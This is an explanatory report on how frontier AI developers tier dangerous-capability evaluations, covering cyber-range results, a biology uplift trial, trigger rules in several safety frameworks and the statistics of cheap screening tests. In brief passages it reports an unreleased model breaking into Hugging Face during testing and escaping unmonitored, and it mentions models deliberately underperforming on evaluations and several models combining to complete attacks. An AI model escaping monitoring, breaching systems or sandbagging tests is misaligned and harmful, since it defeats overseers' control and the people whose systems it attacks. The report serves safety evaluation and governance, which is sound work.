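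Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a version of the model saved at another point in training), which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

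By August 2026, UK AISI and CAISI reported that four publicly released closed models had solved it. The best two solved it in 7 and 6 of 10 attempts, and the most capable American models completed 28.5 steps on average. Kimi K3 solved it in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average.

Ten attempts give a rough estimate of the true success rate. With 3 successes, a standard 95% interval runs from about 11% to 60%, so the increase from 3 to 6 successes could partly be luck. Kimi K3's one completion still shows that the model can attack a small, weakly defended network once it has access.

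"The Last Ones" is easier to attack than a real company's network because AISI built a route through it, nobody defends it, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. A success therefore doesn't show whether the model could breach a well-defended target.

AISI estimates that a full run of this test cost about $85 in computing with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so ten runs would cost about $850. That is close to the $890 ceiling calculated earlier for a whole set of capture-the-flag tasks with the lower token cap. The range belongs in a higher tier because it allows more effort per attempt and takes far more staff time to build and secure.

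#### A harder range

AISI's next major range, Zero Energy, shows how quickly that investment can lose value. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The range has stronger defences than "The Last Ones" and no planted route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

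Two models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. AISI announced the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed; an infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

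*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve runs at $168 would cost about $2,000, much less than five months of specialist work.

The test was easier than AISI intended because a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start, one Windows security feature was off, and no human team was watching for intruders. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. On the other hand, a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person guiding the agent might have improved the results, which AISI called "a floor, not a ceiling". Because the models' success rate was 100%, the range can't show how much harder a target they could manage.

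AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. RAND found another gap when one model saved time and money by building on a break-in that a different model had begun. The Frontier Model Forum likewise warns that testing one model at a time can miss what several could do together. Two models that each stop halfway through an attack might finish it together if one is good at planning and the other at carrying out the plan.

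#### Biology and AI research

In biology, tier 3 mostly means giving experts a low-refusal model and time to work with it. They can ask follow-up questions, supply images of an experiment and check whether the advice would work. This tests how much the model can help someone who knows how to use it. A novice might get much less help from the same model, because they may not notice wrong answers.

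To test how well an agent does AI research, evaluators can give it the eight-hour tasks in RE-Bench and compare its work with that of human experts. METR's 2024 protocol also belongs in this tier because it includes further training and improvements to the scaffold. These tests may need to come earlier than those for misuse by amateurs. The Frontier Model Forum notes that amateurs usually become a serious concern only after wide release, while a highly autonomous model could take unexpected actions inside the developer's own systems.

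### Tier 4: uplift trials and laboratory studies

An uplift trial compares people who have a model's help with similar people who don't, and the difference between the groups is the uplift. In biology, it can depend heavily on whether the task is written or practical. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The non-experts with the model might still fail at the physical work, and testing that requires a laboratory.

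Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Full attendance would have taken 23,868 participant-hours, which would cost about $477,000 at an assumed wage of $20 an hour, before staff, premises and materials.

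The participants received objectives but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was made up of three of the five tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Together, these three tasks model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

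Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio between the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the difference wasn't statistically significant. But the trial couldn't rule out an important effect. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the data are compatible with AI reducing it to about 1.6% or raising it to about 17%.

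#### Signs of a smaller effect

Some of the other results favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on this task, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

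Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range with a 95% probability of containing the true value, under the model) from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes a moderate disadvantage, no effect and more than a doubling. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome. The upper end of the interval is probably the most useful result, because it makes a very large advantage unlikely for these users and models.

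#### Why the trial was inconclusive

The tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the main sequence. With the low success rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A larger pilot study might have revealed the problem, but it would have cost more.

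Weak elicitation may also have hidden some of the models' ability. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. Nobody used more than 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks, which is less than AISI allows for one attempt at a cyber task in its cheaper runs. But heavier users did no better on the cell-growing task, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. More tokens alone would probably not have changed the outcome, though better training or tools might have.

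A tier 4 trial can't replace tier 3 red-teaming, because red-teamers estimate what a skilled person could get from a model, while a trial measures what its participants did get. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

The results were also out of date when they appeared in February 2026, so a developer deciding that month whether to release a new model would have had careful results only for older ones. Most of the work used models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available to participants only in August 2025, with about two weeks left. By publication, Anthropic had released two further versions of Opus, which AISI dates to November 2025 and February 2026.

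Because trials are slow and expensive, the Frontier Model Forum suggests they may work better as periodic studies of risk across the industry than as tests of each new model. Developers could use the results to work out what score on a cheaper bottleneck test corresponds to real help in a laboratory. This trial provides little data for this, since only nine of the 153 participants completed the main sequence.

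## What should send a model to a more expensive tier?

Developers can use four kinds of trigger to decide whether a model needs more expensive tests: a score in a cheap test, a rise in training compute, the time since the last full evaluation, or a change in who can use the model and how. A model can set off one of these without the others, so published frameworks usually combine several.

### What each trigger catches and misses

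A trigger based on benchmark scores responds to what the model can do, however it gained the ability. If a new training method makes a model much better at finding software flaws, its score on a cyber benchmark should rise even if the training run was no bigger than the last one. The trigger fails when the benchmark leaves out the skill that matters, or when the model deliberately performs badly. It also becomes less useful as models improve. Nearly every frontier model now does well on the older biology question sets, so a trigger based on one of them would send nearly every model to the next tier, and running the cheap test first would save the developer little.

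A developer knows the size of a training run before it starts, so a compute trigger leaves time to book experts and test environments. Because training methods improve, some frameworks use effective compute rather than raw operations. Effective compute is the amount an older reference method would have needed to reach the new model's performance. If a developer doubles the number of operations and uses a better method that needs half as many to reach the same performance, effective compute rises fourfold.

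A developer can estimate how much compute the reference method would have needed to match a new model by training a series of models of different sizes with that method. The developer plots their error in predicting text against the compute each one used, then finds the compute that corresponds to the new model's error. Suppose the error is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute and the exponent is only an illustration. Four times the compute multiplies the error by 4^(−0.05), or about 0.93, so a new model would reach the 4× mark when its error was about 7% below that of the last fully tested model.

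This error is an average over a great deal of text, so it can hide a jump in one dangerous skill. It also leaves out much of what developers now do after the main training run. OpenAI explains in *updating our preparedness framework* that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

OpenAI's proposal for industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities has the same weakness. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set capability limit. OpenAI favours basing the limits on perplexity, the measure of text prediction described under tier 0, and on other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture gains from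 step-by-step reasoning and that its values are hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI has published values for its own models, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't check them.

A time trigger catches some improvements that a compute trigger misses. A model whose weights haven't changed can become more useful when someone writes a better scaffold or finds a better way to prompt it, and a repeat test can measure the improvement. But a fixed schedule doesn't adjust to the pace of development. If a developer tests in January and finishes a much stronger model in February, a six-month rule on its own would let the developer wait until July to test the new model.

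A change in access or deployment should trigger a move to a more expensive tier because it gives attackers new options. Customers who are allowed to train the model further may remove its refusals, and a developer that publishes the weights can't take them back. If an earlier evaluation assumed that attackers could only send prompts, its result no longer applies. This trigger only works if the developer knows about the change, and it may not find out that someone has stolen the weights or that a customer has connected the model to specialist biology software.

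### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* shows how these triggers can fit together. It is a draft policy with blanks for each developer's own scores, and most of its details are illustrative. A developer that adopts it can stay with low-cost tests as long as three conditions hold:

- The model is below the general capability threshold, a set of limits on ordinary benchmarks.
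- The model is below the "pre-hazard" thresholds, which are limits on cheap benchmarks related to dangerous skills.
- The model has had no special training on chemical or biological data.

For the general threshold, METR suggests benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, with limits set conservatively below the scores of the best models of early 2024. One is MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 85.7%. The pre-hazard benchmarks cover biology, finding software vulnerabilities, and programming as a stand-in for AI research. On ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures, human experts score 79% and GPT-4o scored 57.4%. METR sets the pre-hazard limits significantly below the scores of both human experts and reference models.

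Suppose a developer chooses limits of 80% on MMLU and 45% on ProtocolQA. Its new model scores 72% on MMLU and 47% on ProtocolQA, and is below the limit on every other test. One result over the limit is enough to start what METR calls the frontier measures. The person responsible must tell the chief executive, an outside auditor and the rest of the company that the measures apply immediately.

The any-one-fails rule will produce false alarms. If a developer used eight benchmarks, and each wrongly flagged 5% of harmless models independently of the others, about 34% of harmless models would go on to full evaluation (1 − 0.95^8). The real figure is probably lower, because a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. These false alarms seem acceptable for a developer that releases only a few models a year, because the rule misses fewer dangerous models.

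The full evaluation tries to rule out a dangerous capability. Evaluators look for a task that a model with that capability could almost certainly do, then put full elicitation effort into getting the model they are testing to do it. This can include further training on harmful tasks. If the model still fails, this is strong evidence that it lacks the capability. Evaluators can sometimes reach the same conclusion by comparing the model's general abilities with those of a model that has already gone through this process. An internal committee and an outside organisation review the report and decide what the developer can rule out.

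After the first full evaluation, the developer repeats the process for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last model that went through it, and at least every six months to track improvements made after training. The template doesn't define effective compute, so a developer that adopts it has to choose a reference method and a way of measuring performance. Developers that choose differently could reach the 4× threshold at different times.

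The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose a developer fully evaluates a model and then releases three more, each with 1.7 times the effective compute of the one before. No single step reaches 4×, but the third release has about 4.9 times the effective compute of the evaluated model. Because METR counts from the last fully evaluated model, the third release triggers a new evaluation. A rule that compared each model with its immediate predecessor would not trigger one.

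METR also has the developer forecast how much training compute would take a model over the limits, and discuss the forecast with the auditor every three to six months. This gives the developer time to prepare the expensive tests.

The early-2024 reference point no longer sorts models well. A developer that keeps it will probably send almost every serious new model to full evaluation. Raising the limits to keep pace with the frontier would clear more models, but once the leading models are dangerous, a model behind them could be dangerous too. The limits therefore have to stay below the capabilities of the weakest model known to be hazardous, however far the best models have advanced.

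### OpenAI's two forms of evaluation

METR wrote its template mainly for developers that don't yet have dangerous models, and warns that its frontier measures may be inadequate for the most advanced models. OpenAI needs a procedure for frequent releases at the frontier. Its *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 (2025), describes two kinds of capability test. Scalable Evaluations are automated tests that every covered model must take before deployment. Deep Dives are more expensive investigations, such as expert red-teaming, laboratory studies in biology or assessments by independent evaluators.

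The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if it is only for internal use. It also covers significant changes in deployment, such as releasing weights, allowing customers to fine-tune a model or adding major features. It covers incremental updates if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. This rule is partly circular, because OpenAI has to test an update to find out how large the gain is.

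Fine-tuned versions of a model that OpenAI has judged to be below its High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. Fine-tuning can matter a lot, as it did for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI trained to find software vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI found it better than Astra on most cyber tasks, including those that Astra did not refuse, so the gain did not come only from fewer refusals. Astra already had OpenAI's highest danger rating for cyber, so GPT-6 Cyber could not move up a level. If the original model had been just below a threshold, the same training could have pushed the new version over it.

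Each Scalable Evaluation has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI decides in advance is a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group then has three options:

- It can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend safeguards.
- It can find that the model has not crossed one and recommend no further action.
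- It can recommend a Deep Dive if it needs more evidence.

The group therefore decides what follows a high score on a Scalable Evaluation, and the framework doesn't require a Deep Dive. Even when automated results suggest that a model is close to Critical, the highest level, the group decides when to request one. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations. Testing by outside evaluators is also discretionary, and depends on whether OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it and whether a suitable evaluator is available.

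The group can also use this discretion to order a Deep Dive for a model with low automated scores if it doubts the tests. OpenAI also describes periodic Deep Dives as a way of checking that the Scalable Evaluations still work. It doesn't commit to an interval, so an automated test could go unchecked for several generations of models.

The first models released under version 2 were o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI reports that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and found that neither model reached the High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

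The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the wide scope of version 2 but finds little in it that would bind the company. Its main objections are that the safeguards against a model acting against its developer's intentions are weak, and that the framework doesn't state what level of assurance safeguards must reach. It also finds some capability thresholds vague, especially the one for cyber. A smaller objection concerns the safety buffer, an allowance for what better elicitation might reveal later. OpenAI accepts that a single round of elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, so the critique argues that the company should add a conservative margin to the result, which the framework doesn't mention. It also notes that version 2 says little about forecasting, which the previous version covered better.

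The buffer could also reduce the pressure to rush tests. OpenAI aims to finish its tests before deployment and, according to the critique, has rushed them in the past to avoid delaying a release. If earlier tests left a sufficient buffer, a developer could release a modest update and finish the slower tests afterwards. Otherwise, the only safe options are to wait or to apply the safeguards anyway.

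OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion policy for California law and the EU code, that it has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. This can avoid an expensive test, but the resulting safeguards may restrict a model that didn't need them.

### Which version of OpenAI's framework is in force

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025 and was probably still in force in November 2026, although OpenAI had announced a rewrite. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI thought the framework no longer fit the systems it was building. OpenAI had concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber, and one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face during testing.

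Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the existing framework. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rated Astra Critical and linked to the page that had announced version 2. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating in November. Its list of safety news, *Safety*, shows no new framework among the posts from 7 October to 9 November.

OpenAI wrote in version 2 of its framework that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Astra apparently reached Critical before that update, which is awkward for OpenAI.

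Astra is also an example of early signs leading to fuller testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the evidence about Astra as preliminary, and the company ran more evaluations before confirming the Critical rating in September. Constantin reports that OpenAI had applied new monitoring to all Astra use with tools since 7 August, more than three weeks before the final rating. Adding the safeguard first seems right, because a developer that waits for the expensive result before protecting a model leaves it less protected while the danger is most uncertain.

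### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the EU code

Anthropic once used almost the same numbers as METR's template. Under version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, a preliminary assessment checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one to have a comprehensive assessment. A model counted as notably more capable if its effective compute had risen fourfold, judged by automated tests in the relevant fields, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation had accumulated. The official responsible for the policy could also order a comprehensive assessment when neither condition applied.

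Version 3.0 took effect in February 2026 and is built around Risk Reports, which Anthropic planned to publish every three to six months. Each report assesses the risk from the company's models more broadly. This approach relies more on a schedule and Anthropic's judgement, and less on a measured jump between two models.

Google DeepMind has also moved away from fixed multiples. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The 2025 versions instead use early warning evaluations with an "alert threshold", a score set low enough to give warning if a model might reach a dangerous capability level before the next round of tests. When a model reaches the threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the dangerous level and brings in outside experts if needed,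 but the framework doesn't prescribe a particular expensive test.

Providers that sign the EU's code of practice choose the trigger points for its lighter-touch evaluations, which can be automated. The code's examples include elapsed time, training compute, stages of development, user access and the tools available to the model. Providers must still complete the full assessment before release, even if one of these tests gives a weak result. They must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model whose risks haven't changed.

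| Framework | Cheaper tests | What leads to more expensive tests | When testing or review recurs | Room for judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's template | General and hazard-related benchmarks, during development and before deployment | Reaching any one limit, or special training on chemical or biological data | At 4× effective compute, and at least every six months | Little over when to test, more over what the results mean |
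| OpenAI, version 2 | Scalable Evaluations for every covered model | A Safety Advisory Group recommendation | With each covered deployment, with no fixed interval for Deep Dives | Wide |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Automated and other tests that feed into its risk assessments | Anthropic's assessment of the risk; version 2 used 4× effective compute or six months | Risk Reports every three to six months | Wider than in version 2 |
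| Google DeepMind, 2025 versions | Early warning evaluations | Reaching an alert threshold, followed by a review | Often enough to keep a safety margin | Moderate; the alert is preset but the response isn't |
| EU code | Lighter-touch evaluations at trigger points | Plans to put the model on the market | Updated reports every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Providers choose the trigger points, but the full assessment is compulsory |

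METR's template has the clearest rule for moving to expensive tests, but it is only an example for others to adapt. The EU code is the strictest about full assessment before release, though it lets providers decide what happens between lighter tests. OpenAI's automated tests have preset thresholds, but people decide what follows.

### What a six-month interval allows

Six months is a long time at the current rate of progress. A model's task horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it can complete about half the time. If the horizons of the best models double every four months, they grow over m months by a factor of

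growth = 2^(m/4)

If the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, in six months. A developer whose best model could handle four-hour tasks at the last full evaluation might have one that handles eleven-hour tasks by the next, six months later. Task length would grow about 1.7 times if evaluations were three months apart, and 8 times if they were a year apart.

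The result is sensitive to the doubling time. Horizons would grow about 1.8-fold between six-monthly tests if they doubled every seven months, and fourfold if they doubled every three. An interval that gave a comfortable margin when a developer wrote its policy can therefore become too long if the doubling time shortens.

The formula also gives an upper limit for the alert threshold. Suppose a developer decides that a model with a 16-hour horizon would need much stronger safeguards. An alert set close to 16 hours would come too late to prepare them. If the developer tests every six months, it should set the alert at no more than 16 / 2.8, or about 5.7 hours. If it also needs a month to analyse the results and prepare the safeguards, it has to allow for seven months of growth, and the limit falls to about 4.8 hours.

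This calculation depends on smooth progress, but a new model can bring a year's improvement at once. It also depends on horizons measured mostly on software tasks being a fair guide to other dangerous skills, which is doubtful for laboratory work. A developer should therefore test each major new model when it appears, and use fixed-interval tests as a backstop to catch changes that didn't come with a new model. It could also shorten the interval when recent results show faster growth, much as Google DeepMind allows for its early warning evaluations.

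### Automatic triggers or judgement

An automatic trigger stops a team under deadline pressure from skipping a test. It also guards against honest mistakes, since a release team may believe that its model is harmless and that a two-month investigation would waste money. If the rule is public, an outsider with the right data can check whether the developer followed it. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to order an expensive test when it thought one was needed.

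OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face shows how underestimating a model's capability can leave it without a safeguard. Constantin reports that the model that escaped was not under the monitoring OpenAI later made compulsory. According to Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as its Sol model, and accepts using about 20% extra compute. The rule concerns monitoring rather than evaluation, but it works as an automatic trigger because it applies to every model in the covered group, whether or not anyone predicts that the model will misbehave.

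One argument for using judgement is that the available measures are poor. Benchmarks go out of date, their questions leak into training data, and effective compute doesn't account for improvements made after training. An experienced evaluator can notice that a low score came from a broken tool, or that a model did surprisingly well on the few hardest tasks, which a strict rule wouldn't catch. A strict rule may also send a model to an expensive trial that is unnecessary, for example because the developer has already applied every safeguard that a high result would require.

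Developers can also work around a precise rule. A developer that has to repeat its evaluations at 4× effective compute might stop a training run at 3.9×, or choose a reference method that gives a lower estimate. Judgement offers some protection against this if the person deciding is independent of the release team.

Preset rules and evaluators' judgement can work together if the rules set a minimum and judgement can only add to it. Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came close to this. Either of its preset conditions called for a comprehensive assessment, and an official could order one when neither applied. A developer could adopt the same design and set the minimum with a preset score, a limit on effective compute growth, a maximum interval between tests and a list of changes in access. Evaluators could then move a model to a more expensive tier because of something they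 saw in a transcript, but nobody could cancel a required test simply because they expected a low result.

Some expensive tests will still not happen, because the test environment isn't secure enough or the official responsible for approval refuses the run. The developer then needs a rule for what to do without the result. Under METR's template, a developer that can't find reasonably strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability must put the corresponding protections in place, halting development and deployment if necessary until it has done so. This also gives the developer a reason to pay for the test, since it needs a convincing low result to avoid the cost of those protections.

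## How often will a cheap test miss a dangerous model?

A developer that gives full evaluations only to the models that do well on a cheap test is using that test as a screen. Here, a dangerous model is one that has crossed a capability threshold. The screen's sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of safe models that it flags. Before releasing a model that the screen has cleared, the developer also needs to know what share of cleared models are dangerous.

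### A worked example

Suppose a developer produces 40 model versions a year, and 4 of them are dangerous. The cheap test costs $5,000 and the full test costs $500,000. These numbers are invented, though $500,000 is about what the participants' time cost in the laboratory trial described earlier. The cheap test flags 95% of dangerous versions and 20% of safe ones.

On average, the cheap test flags 3.8 dangerous versions and 7.2 safe ones, so 11 get the full test. The developer pays $200,000 for cheap tests and $5.5 million for full ones, a total of $5.7 million. Full tests of all 40 versions would cost $20 million. The developer therefore saves $14.3 million but misses an average of 0.2 dangerous versions a year, or one every five years.

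With a sensitivity of 70%, the screen flags only 2.8 dangerous versions a year and misses 1.2. Ten versions go on to the full test, and the bill falls to $5.2 million. The developer saves money because the screen misses one more dangerous version, which then isn't examined, but a manager who saw only the spending would think the evaluation team had become more efficient.

The share of cleared versions that are dangerous is

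(1 − s) × d / [(1 − s) × d + (1 − f) × (1 − d)]

where s is the sensitivity, f the false positive rate and d the share of all versions that are dangerous. The table applies this formula to the two cases above and to two others, and assumes that the full test never makes a mistake.

| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Dangerous versions out of 40 | Full tests a year | Yearly cost | Dangerous versions missed a year | Share of cleared versions that are dangerous |
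|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 4 | 11 | $5.7 million | 0.2 | 0.7% |
| 70% | 20% | 4 | 10 | $5.2 million | 1.2 | 4% |
| 99% | 40% | 4 | 18.4 | $9.4 million | 0.04 | 0.2% |
| 95% | 20% | 20 | 23 | $11.7 million | 1 | 5.9% |

The screen in the last row is as good as the one in the first, but half the versions are now dangerous. A cleared version is therefore more than eight times as likely to be dangerous as in the first row. For a developer near the frontier, the same test can thus become less safe to rely on.

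### When the full test is worth its price

The developer should run the full test when

chance of danger given the cheap result × chance that the full test detects it × harm avoided > cost of the test + cost of delay

Suppose a dangerous version released without extra safeguards has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of damage, which the safeguards would prevent. The harm avoided is then $50 million on average. If the developer has already applied those safeguards, the harm avoided is close to zero, and the full test is hard to justify on these grounds.

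Assume also that the full test detects 90% of dangerous versions and that waiting for it costs the developer $1 million, bringing the total cost of each full test to $1.5 million. With the 95% screen, a flagged version has a 35% chance of being dangerous, which makes the full test worth about $15.5 million, so the developer should run it. A cleared version has a 0.7% chance, which makes the full test worth about $310,000, so the developer should skip it.

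With the 70% screen, a full test of a cleared version is worth $1.8 million, which is more than it costs. The rule then requires a full test of every version, so the screen serves no purpose. The same happens with the better screen if the chance of damage is 10% instead of 1%, because a full test of a cleared version is then worth $3.1 million. The decision whether to test cleared models can therefore depend on a probability that nobody knows to within a factor of ten. The decision for flagged models is much less sensitive, since the full test would still be worth running if the harm were only a third as large.

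### Why the inputs are hard to estimate

Sensitivity is hard to measure because the developer doesn't usually find out which cleared models were dangerous. If the developer runs full tests only on flagged models, every dangerous model it knows about is one the screen caught. The screen will then appear to have a sensitivity of 100%, however many dangerous models it has missed.

Full tests of every version would remove this bias, but there would still be too few dangerous versions to estimate the screen's sensitivity precisely. If four versions a year are dangerous, a screen with 70% sensitivity has a 24% chance of flagging them all (0.7^4), so a year without a miss is weak evidence of high sensitivity. The screen would have to flag 59 dangerous versions in a row to show with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is at least 95%, which would take almost 15 years at that rate.

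The versions are also related. Forty versions might come from only three or four base models, and a fault that hides a skill in one version will probably hide it in the others from the same base. An average of 0.2 misses a year could then mean many years without a miss, followed by several at once.

Sensitivity also depends on how far a model has gone past the threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe this with a mathematical model that places danger on a single scale. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level of danger that any test has detected. If a model's true level is y and the threshold is y\*, the chance that testing misses the crossing is

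P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y\* to y

where r(u) is the rate at which the tests detect danger at level u. If the rate is a constant k, the chance is exp(−k(y − y\*)).

One of their scenarios has a threshold of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and its results match a rate of 0.5. A model at level 6 then has a 61% chance of going undetected, and a model at level 10 has an 8% chance. But if the evaluators have built few tests for levels above 6, so the rate there drops to 0.1, the chance of a miss at level 10 is about 40%. If the threshold is in a range with few tests, the chance is above 80%.

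In the model, if danger rises by one level at each step, testing at the lower constant rate detects the crossing about 1.5 steps late on average, compared with 0.5 steps at four times that rate. These averages exclude crossings that testing never detects.

Adding easy questions below the threshold would not reduce these misses. The evaluator needs tests at and beyond the threshold, which are usually harder to build. But an evaluator who spends the whole budget on those tests gets little warning as models approach the threshold. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers. They also simulate competition between developers reducing spending on new tests. In that simulation, early investment keeps the estimates accurate for a while, but they fall far behind just past the threshold.

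Bova and colleagues' model assumes that tests never give false positives, and it places dangers on a single scale, which real dangers don't fit neatly. They also considered published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and concluded that it is hard to infer detection rates from such results. Their model is useful for working out where misses will build up, but it can't provide the sensitivity figure that the screening example needs.

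### How far can evaluators shrink a test?

Researchers have made ordinary benchmarks much smaller. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, studied HELM, a broad set of language tests. Running it on a single model could cost more than $10,000 or take more than 4,000 GPU-hours. Their method, Flash-HELM, first estimates a new model's rank with a few questions, then tests models near the top more thoroughly. It used up to 200 times less computation and ranked models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark.

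According to Hugging Face, a method called tinyBenchmarks reduced MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

Agent tests shrink much less: Ndzomga's method makes them 1.8 to 3.3 times smaller, though Hugging Face gives the range as 2 to 3.5 times. The method keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, because a task that nearly every agent passes or fails reveals little about which agent is better. The information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of solving the task, and is greatest at p = 0.5.

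These methods mainly preserve rankings, which is not enough when a developer has to compare a score with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60%, three older models score 40%, 50% and 55%, and a new one scores 62%. A shortened test that estimates the new model's score at 58% would rank all four correctly but still clear a dangerous model.

Ndzomga found that a shortened test predicts agents' rankings more reliably than their scores. The correlation between the shortened and full rankings, where 1 is a perfect match, stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 under different conditions. The share of the variation in full scores that the shortened test predicted fell from 90% to 54% in one comparison, and to 65% when the agents used unfamiliar scaffolds. On one web-browsing benchmark with an unfamiliar scaffold, the predictions were worse than guessing the average score.

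Ndzomga's method of selecting tasks is especially risky for danger screening because it drops any task that fewer than 30% of earlier agents solved, and a new dangerous skill is likely to show up first on tasks that earlier models failed. The method also needs enough tasks of medium difficulty. One scientific coding benchmark had only four, and a dangerous-capability test that almost every model fails would also have too few.

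Perlitz and colleagues found that evaluators could safely use fewer questions within each subject, but that dropping whole subjects made the results unreliable. A developer could therefore ask fewer questions about each part of a weapons project but should not leave a part out. They also found that evaluators couldn't reliably identify the best model from scores on the HELM benchmark, even at full size. This is a problem when screening for danger, because the top-scoring models are the most likely to be dangerous.

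Shortened tests are still useful for checking whether a new model is weaker than one that full testing has already cleared, because that check is about how the two models rank. A new model that scores well below the older one probably needs no further testing. For models close to the threshold, the evaluator should put the hardest tasks back.

### Estimating rare success from partial progress

A cheap test can also miss a capability because the model succeeds only rarely. If a model completes an attack in 1 attempt out of 600, an evaluator who makes ten attempts will almost certainly see only failures, while an attacker who makes thousands will probably succeed. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues proposed two ways of estimating such small probabilities without making hundreds of attempts. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues later tested both in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent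 Capabilities* (2024).

The first is the milestone method. The evaluator divides the task into steps that the agent must complete in order and starts it at the beginning of each step, as if it had already done everything before. The evaluator then multiplies the success rates:

P(task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 after step 1) × … × P(last step after all the others)

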